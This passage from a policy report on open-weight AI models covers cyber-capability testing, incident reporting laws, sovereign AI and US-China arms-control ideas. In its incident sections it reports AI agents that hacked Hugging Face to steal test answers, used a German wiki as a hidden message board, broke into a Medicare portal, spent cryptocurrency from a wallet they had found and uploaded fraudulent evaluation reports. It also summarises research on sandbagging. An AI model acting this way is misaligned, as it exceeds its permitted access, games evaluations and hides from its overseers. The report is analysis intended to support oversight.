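| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time it was used, although AISI had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

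AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models were tested with their hacking protections disabled, so the results do not reflect what the models do in public use. This limit is important for judging what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do today, but it matters much less for the spread of the capability, because an attacker could remove the protections from an open-weight model of the same ability.

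A configuration error is a more serious problem for both purposes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the error gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

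Zero Energy also had automated defences but no live security team, which might have stopped the models. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt, and the change since then is too large to dismiss.

The NCSC was able to respond before criminals had a model this capable. Its public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

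### Forecasting what open-weight models will do

A test of a closed model can give early warning about open-weight ones. Adding the measured lag to the date when a closed model first had an ability gives an estimate of when open-weight models will have it. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months.

The Last Ones offers a rough check on the method. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that AISI reported the first complete solution, by Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Adding four to seven months gives August to November for the first open-weight model to do the same. Kimi K3 did it in July, slightly earlier than that range. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and a forecast of reliable success would have needed a later date.

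We can apply the same calculation to Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around 17 November 2026. An open-weight model might first be able to break into a network like this one four to seven months later, between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

The evidence allows a wider range than that. GPT-6 Astra, the older model, also solved the simulation, so the count should start from its release, which would move the whole range earlier. But AISI measured the lag with easier tests and has cautioned against using the figure to predict large jumps.

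The forecast also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. A cautious government would prepare for early spring 2027, though the first success could well come near the end of the year. Even this rough date is useful, because defenders can start work without an exact one.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

A model's score depends partly on the software around it. To attack a network, a model needs a program that lets it run commands, see the results and keep notes over many hours. Testers also have to decide how much text it may produce before they stop it. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a higher text limit or different prompts. It describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right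 approach.

Test results also become outdated. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Now that they are public, anyone can fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks or give it better tools. One test initially covers every copy of a published model, because the copies are identical, but it becomes less reliable as people alter them. Governments would need to repeat the tests on the strongest modified versions, some of which may never be public.

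Some models might also score below their ability on a test. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could train a model to fail at dangerous tasks, or a model might underperform without anyone intending it. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their normal scores on general tests. This is weak evidence that they would do so uninstructed.

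Open weights make it easier to uncover abilities that a model hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. A government can fine-tune any model it has downloaded, but it needs the company's help to fine-tune a closed one.

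### Washington's debate over open weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the year's main argument about restricting open-weight models. It nearly matched the leading American models in general ability at a much lower price. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day.

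In weeks of discussion, senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open-weight models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against the restrictions.

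The companies on each side had a lot of money at stake. Restrictions would have protected OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

#### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publication is irreversible. There is already some evidence of harm. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide access to closed models, so open weights are not the only source of harm. The NCSC also said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

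#### The case against it

On 24 July a large group of companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix more problems when they can examine a model themselves. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure.

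The argument about defenders has some support. Axios reported in August that closed models were refusing legitimate requests from many of them. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, which helps large security firms more than an unvetted small hospital.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When researchers find a flaw in a program, its developers can fix it, and users who install the fix are safer. But if researchers find that a model is good at hacking, attackers can keep using it even after its developers release a safer version.

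The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes Dario Amodei as objecting to a ban on American companies using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He supported chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to The Next Web (2026).

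Amodei's objection is hard to answer. A ban on American publication would have been no more effective at the end of 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The case for a ban would be stronger if an American company planned to publish a frontier model, since that could bring open-weight models' lag behind the frontier close to zero.

#### The outcome

The administration stepped back and turned to making American models more competitive. In Mozilla's summary, Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Officials showed companies the testing framework on 4 August. It states that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release, but officials told the companies that they might still extend it to such models.

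In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Testing without a right of access

Agreements with the IAEA oblige a state to let its inspectors in. The Model Additional Protocol lets them visit many other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. A government can still refuse, as Iran has since June 2025, but refusing breaks a legal commitment, and other governments can treat it as a warning.

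AI testers have no comparable right. AISI could examine GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with its protections off, because OpenAI allowed it. If OpenAI had said no, AISI would have had to wait for the public version, which might have refused most of its requests. The mandatory tests that Amodei supports would create something closer to a right of access in the United States, but they would not cover Moonshot.

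Testers do not need such a right for open-weight models, because they can download the weights, remove the refusals and repeat the test as often as they like without asking the developer. Evaluation as intelligence therefore survives the spread as long as governments pay for skilled testers and enough chips.

Governments can examine models in this way unless developers keep them private, and testing those private models would give the earliest warning. A right of access would add most there, but only the few governments with frontier developers on their territory could impose one.

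## Does incident reporting survive the spread?

Governments can learn from incident reports what a model did outside a test, which may be something nobody thought to test for. For a report to reach a government, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI model, and have a duty, or at least a good reason, to report it. Everyone needs a definition of an incident so that they know when to report, and an organization has to read the report and act on it.

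The main AI laws leave nearly all incident reporting to the developer. That makes sense for a closed model, because the developer runs it and keeps records of what it does. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no such records.

### What developers must report

California, New York and the EU each require the developers of the largest models to report incidents.

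| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services (in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police) | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
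| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

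The EU's Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. It gives them two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York's deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the first version of its law, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

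California defines reportable incidents narrowly. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, counts the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign spy agency secretly copied a model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. The EU's Code treats such a theft as a serious breach that must be reported within five days.

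SB 53 also does little about weaker models. In its opening findings, the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. For now, frontier developers can choose whether to report incidents with their smaller models.

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published any incident reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will release only an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. EU reports also go only to the authorities. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to describe a weakness that attackers could use. But after 11 months of California's law and 16 of the EU's, outsiders can't tell how many reports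 developers have filed, if any.

### An attack below the threshold

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face wrote that an intruder had broken in through a malicious dataset and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The local news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had given them.

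SB 53 did not require a report when frontier models attacked another company without a person directing them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". No one is known to have died, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of a catastrophe. The closest reporting category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but that behaviour must be reported only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which gives a developer a lot of room to argue that it doesn't.

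California may close this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop AI safety regulations in September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). OpenAI now wants a stricter law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Another case that summer caused even less measurable harm. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they were using as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. The company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki as a research finding about misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's wishes. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within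 weeks* points out that the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into the EU's categories either. OpenAI's distinction is reasonable, but nobody outside the company could check how OpenAI applied it.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports. A month later the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public.

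The four newest reports all described incidents from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model grading its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another incident, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

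By contrast, OpenAI disclosed within ten days an incident on 6 October in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). That may be why it caught this case sooner, though one quick disclosure is weak evidence.

Outsiders would know much less about these failures if OpenAI had not chosen to publish them. But the company decides which cases to include, how serious to call them and how much to say. Its report on the hospital data, for example, did not name the government website. A company that looked less carefully, or published less, would appear to have a better record. The number of voluntary reports is therefore a poor guide to which developer's models are safest.

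### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case is a breach of Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
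| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The agent was an internal model without the usual protections. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to be involved at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026)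 reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have sped up that search. After recording the breach, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to write to the agency. California's 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, but only if the breach met the law's definition. That report would have gone to an office in California. None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to tell the victim.

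OpenAI also chose where to send its warning, and it picked an inbox for tips from the public, where nearly 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. The Australian government then took more than a week to tell its cybersecurity coordinator and AI Safety Institute. Australia plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting duty in that law would work much better with a staffed office to receive the reports.

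### When the developer cannot see the harm

OpenAI could search for the Medicare breach because its own computers had run the agent. If a criminal had used a downloaded model for the same attack, the model's developer would have had nothing to search. SB 53 would still apply to a developer that published a frontier model and later discovered a qualifying incident, but the developer might well learn of it from the news.

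Victims are usually the first to notice harm, and many already have to report it. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. This duty applies whether or not the attacker used AI, so it covers attacks that use open-weight models equally well. But victims can rarely tell which model was behind an intrusion. Hugging Face recognised that an AI agent was involved, but the public didn't learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward.

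If the attacker rented computers, the cloud host may know more, because it may have records of what the attacker asked the model to do, but New York's reporting duty does not cover hosts.

Security firms can compare attacks on many clients and notice when the same tool keeps appearing. But clients pay them to be discreet, so a firm may publish a general trend and keep individual cases private.

The best source of information about an accident is usually the deployer, the business or agency using the model. A hospital that adapted an open-weight model knows which version gave a patient the wrong advice, but it has reason to fear a lawsuit if it reports the error. A criminal deployer won't report anything.

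Researchers can download an open model's weights and try to reproduce a failure, which they often can't do with a closed model. SB 53 lets any member of the public file a report, but the emergency office isn't required to review reports unless they come from developers. Outside evaluators who speak up also get no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

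### Which model was it?

Investigators can sometimes tell which AI model an attacker used. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that used an AI model to generate commands to run on infected computers. It sent its requests to an Alibaba open-weight model through Hugging Face's service, so investigators could read the model's name in the code. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, the code would have shown at most the server's address.

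Without a clue like that, investigators have only the results, such as stolen files, some code or perhaps a convincing email. Several models could have produced any of these, and fine-tuning changes a model's typical output. A distilled model may also write like the model whose outputs it was trained on, which would lead investigators to the wrong company. Developers can train a model to leave a statistical pattern in its text, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the pattern with further training.

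A hospital under attack has little need to know which model the attacker used, because it has to fix the same vulnerability either way. The government needs to know, at least roughly, so it can judge whether open-weight models are adding to the harm and which abilities to worry about next. But it may not need to identify the model in every case. Britain's NCSC, for example, could attribute cheaper attacks partly to open models without doing so.

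### Notification after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for nearly three days. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms. The government admitted the accident that evening.

Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a radioactive release might affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. More than 120 states have joined. The convention has no penalties, and each government judges for itself whether a release could matter to its neighbours. It also doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said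 they would report these voluntarily.

A radioactive release in 2017 shows that these gaps are real. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government ever accepted responsibility.

The IAEA has also run an Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995 to track the theft, loss and smuggling of nuclear and other radioactive material. About 145 participating states have reported more than 4,000 incidents dating back to 1993, roughly 350 of them with a known or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Most details are shared only among the participants. Because reporting is voluntary, governments can leave out incidents they prefer to hide, and the database also omits losses that nobody has noticed.

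Both systems kept working as reactors and radioactive materials spread to many more countries, largely because neither depends on the supplier. The country where an accident happens gives the warning, even if a foreign company built the reactor. When police seize smuggled uranium, their government can report it before anyone knows where it came from. Taking part is also less of a burden for governments than accepting inspectors, because they share only a few facts and face no automatic punishment.

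AI reporting could copy those features, but the physical evidence would be much harder to reproduce. Radiation crosses borders and neighbours can measure it, so a government that stays silent risks embarrassment. Investigators can also analyse seized uranium for signs of how and where it was made. But an AI-assisted attack may look like an ordinary one, and the country it came from may know nothing about it.

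### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents alongside a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government appears to have publicly explained what counts as an incident, how quickly one must warn the other, or whether the channel covers private companies and open-weight models.

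A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. But the US government can't make that call until it learns of the incident itself. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and American law did not clearly require it to tell anyone. Even if a company reports an incident to California, SB 53 lets state officials decide whether to forward the report to the federal government.

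After an attack with an open-weight model, a government would often know only that it had been attacked. The channel could still be useful for asking whether the other government was responsible, or for sharing signs of a criminal group attacking both countries. Neither government would have to prove which model the group used, but each would have to believe the other's answer.

### What would keep working

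How well incident reporting does on the four-question test depends on what the reporter can see. Developers report from their own records, and they have none for copies that other people run. Victims can still report the damage, because it remains visible however widely the model spreads.

A government can get developers' reports from perhaps ten companies, though its laws may not cover those abroad. Reports of harm have to come from thousands of hospitals, businesses and hosts, many of which would rather keep quiet. Governments already collect such reports under cybersecurity law. They could add a few questions about whether AI seems to have been involved, which model it was and how the victim knows. They would have to accept "unknown" as an answer, because otherwise people would guess.

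For any one capability, a developer's report is most useful before an open-weight model catches up. If a closed model does something by accident, someone may be able to do it deliberately with a downloaded model a few months later. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, so a 15-day reporting deadline leaves defenders most of that time to prepare. OpenAI took 83 days to warn Australia, which would use up about two-thirds of a four-month lag. Reports from victims stay useful after open-weight models catch up, but they arrive only after someone has been harmed.

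## Can assurances, agreements or threats restrain those who hold the capability?

Many states that could have built nuclear weapons held back partly because of what other governments promised or threatened. Governments may now want to hedge with AI too by having their own models, because hospitals and ministries that use a foreign company's model could lose access to it overnight.

### AI latency for Europe

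When Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed "AI latency" in May 2026, they were looking for a middle course. They think Europe can't afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully independent European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take a decade. But if Europe only buys American AI, it has nothing to fall back on in a crisis. They want a group of willing countries to maintain the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly. The plan has five elements:

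1. A permanent programme to distil, fine-tune and adapt leading open-weight models.
2. Shared computing power and datasets on the members' own territory.
3. Staff who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing data to safety.
4. Governments that buy some open-source systems and can routinely switch between suppliers.
5. An agreed trigger for putting the capacity to use.

Ward-Jackson and McBride compare the trigger to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The trigger might be a sudden export restriction or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. If members haven't agreed on the trigger beforehand, they may still be arguing about it when they most need a replacement.

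A test case came a month later, when the US export order of 12 June led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The order was a sudden export restriction, but other American models were still available, so members could easily have disagreed about whether it was a crisis.

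Even an immediate decision to train a new model would not have produced one in 18 days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 90 days on 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips. A ministry that lost access in June would have needed an open-weight model already installed and staff who had practised switching to it. For short interruptions, the fourth element is therefore more useful than the capacity to train a new model.

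#### Dependence on open weights

Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to copy Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which adapts foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies may publish less in future. Chavez (2026) reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Meta judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach.

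Many other countries depend on the same few suppliers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. Most of the projects to build AI models that disclose their starting point fine-tune foreign open-weight models, three-fifths of which are American.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight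 models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

China also has reasons to keep publishing. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes support for open weights as a hedge against American chip controls. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

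The draft also exempts access through apps and programming interfaces. If China stopped publishing weights but kept selling access, a country that had adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would depend on Beijing instead.

A Chinese ban on publishing models would weaken AI latency but not end it. The lag would roughly double, but Europe could keep every model it had already downloaded, and American companies would still publish some. If every developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow from about three months at the end of 2026 to about 15 months a year later.

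#### Building from scratch in South Korea

Governments can avoid this dependence by training their own models. CNAS finds that about 40 per cent of national model projects now do so, because their governments fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

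South Korea's national AI model project, one of the more ambitious programmes, began in June 2025 with five teams and aims for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading frontier models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By August 2026 three teams remained. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government had eliminated the start-up Motif, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the three remaining teams' models scored between 31 and 37. Officials said Motif's model was harder to use. Putting usability first is defensible for a government that wants a working substitute, but the decision also shows that there is no agreed measure of when a model is good enough.

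The government may have concluded that the project is too small. Renting chips for the three teams for six months costs about 120 billion won, according to An (2026) on the Korean news site inews24. A separate frontier programme, due to start in March 2027, has a budget of 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion), according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

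### Guaranteed access

American protection reduced Japan's need for a bomb. Similarly, a firm promise of access to frontier models could give an ally most of what it wants from a national model, probably with a better model than it could build itself.

The promise is hard to make believable. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts complain Washington improvises its decisions about access to advanced models. The June order did not exempt allies. In CSET's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez points to a more basic mismatch: the United States offers partners control over how they deploy American technology, but many of them want to rely less on the United States.

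A more credible promise would have to limit what Washington could do suddenly. It could include a long notice period, or an exemption for allies from emergency orders. An American company could also keep a copy of its model in a guarded data centre on an ally's territory, much as the United States stations nuclear weapons in some NATO countries. That would make a sudden cut-off harder, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

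Even a credible promise of access to American AI would probably reduce hedging less than nuclear guarantees did. When South Korea pursued a bomb, it risked losing American protection, whereas a country that trains its own language model risks little beyond the money. A national model also has everyday uses, such as processing confidential records or working in a language that foreign companies neglect. CNAS expects that no country, including America's closest allies, will accept full dependence on American AI. It recommends making access more predictable and helping partners build their own capability with American technology.

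It is also unclear how much safety would improve if governments hedged less. Chavez found that 43 of 50 government-backed language model projects had published their weights in some form or planned to. Governments that hedge in this way add to the supply of open-weight models, but so far their models are much weaker than those already available to download. For now, guaranteed access would improve relations between allies more than it would prevent misuse.

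### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), as Hatz summarises it, proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and together keeping essential inputs such as chips from states that don't take part. A government would accept safety rules in exchange for technology it couldn't easily get elsewhere.

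O'Keefe took the idea for a chip agreement from Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. It led to the IAEA, but it also spread latent capability. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Members of a chip agreement would face the same problem, because chips sold for hospital use can also train military models.

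Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, warn that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries with AI and those without it. Many governments make the same complaint about the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They don't expect a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

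The spread of open-weight models has also weakened the bargain since 2024, because a state that refuses the safety rules can still download a model only a few months behind the frontier. The club would mainly be offering the chips to run such models at scale and to train new ones. Chips are still valuable, particularly to a country with few of them, but they give the club less leverage than exclusive access to frontier models would.

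### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats could restrain the great powers. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival.
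2. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They would have the means. They could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. Because every government expects this, none makes an all-out bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want governments to build large data centres away from cities, let rivals verify more of what they are doing, and spell out how they would escalate.

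The argument depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, and Jason Ross Arnold disputes that they would in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellite images can easily show a large data centre but not its purpose, and a breakthrough in algorithms might leave no outward sign. A government could act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it acts on suspicion.

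It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. Leading companies improve their models every few months, and no single release clearly begins a bid for dominance. Sabotage may achieve little, since a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model in several places and resume training elsewhere after losing a data centre. Supporters can reply that deterrence needs only a serious risk of failure, and that the prospect of losing billions of dollars' worth of chips would make any government hesitate. That is plausible for the largest projects, which need the most hardware.

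#### The evidence from Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest real case. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept expanding the programme. Both countries bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. These attacks support the claim that states will sometimes attack a rival's technology before it is finished.

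Iran kept enriching uranium under years of threats, so its case is poor evidence that expecting an attack restrains anyone. The attackers also waited about three years after Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week, which suggests that even governments with good intelligence may hesitate to attack. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the bombing, and sabotage could similarly drive an AI project into hiding.

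Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China and the United States both have them, so either would take a far greater risk by bombing the other's data centres than Israel and the United States took in Iran. MAIM is more credible between them as a threat of covert sabotage, which a government can deny, but Iran recovered from that kind of sabotage.

Nor would destroying a data centre remove a model that people had already downloaded.

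### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI at two summits in recent months. The September meeting in Washington led to the dialogue and the incident channel. AsiaOne notes that the two countries had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

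Neither summit produced a limit on training or on the release of weights. The two governments may still share an interest in keeping dangerous models from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the bomb. China's commerce ministry said its proposed controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The United States gave similar reasons for its June order. An agreement to test models for such abilities before publishing them would restrict either government less than a limit on its own most advanced work.

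Technical cooperation on safety may be difficult. Hatz reviews a study by Ding (2024) of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For complex technologies, written information was not enough, so experts had to work closely together. This required trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive details. Similarly, an AI company that helped a foreign rival protect the rival's model might have to reveal something about how its own model works.

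#### Checking a limit on training

If the two governments did agree that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would first need to find the large concentrations of chips. They could compare sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips with the number of chips in declared data centres. Power use could also reveal a secret site. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts with cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A state could make the work harder to notice by dividing it among smaller sites, although training is usually less efficient when the chips are far apart.

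Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep an account of the training run. Inspectors would pick some of the saved records and repeat small parts of the training to check the account. If a developer had hidden a large run, its chips would probably hold records that matched no declared work.

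The method would let inspectors confirm a limit without watching every calculation, but it needs chips that record their work reliably and that their owners can't tamper with. Inspectors would also need some access to the developer's data and methods, though they could run the checks on computers at the developer's site to reduce the risk of leaks.

#### Breakout time for training

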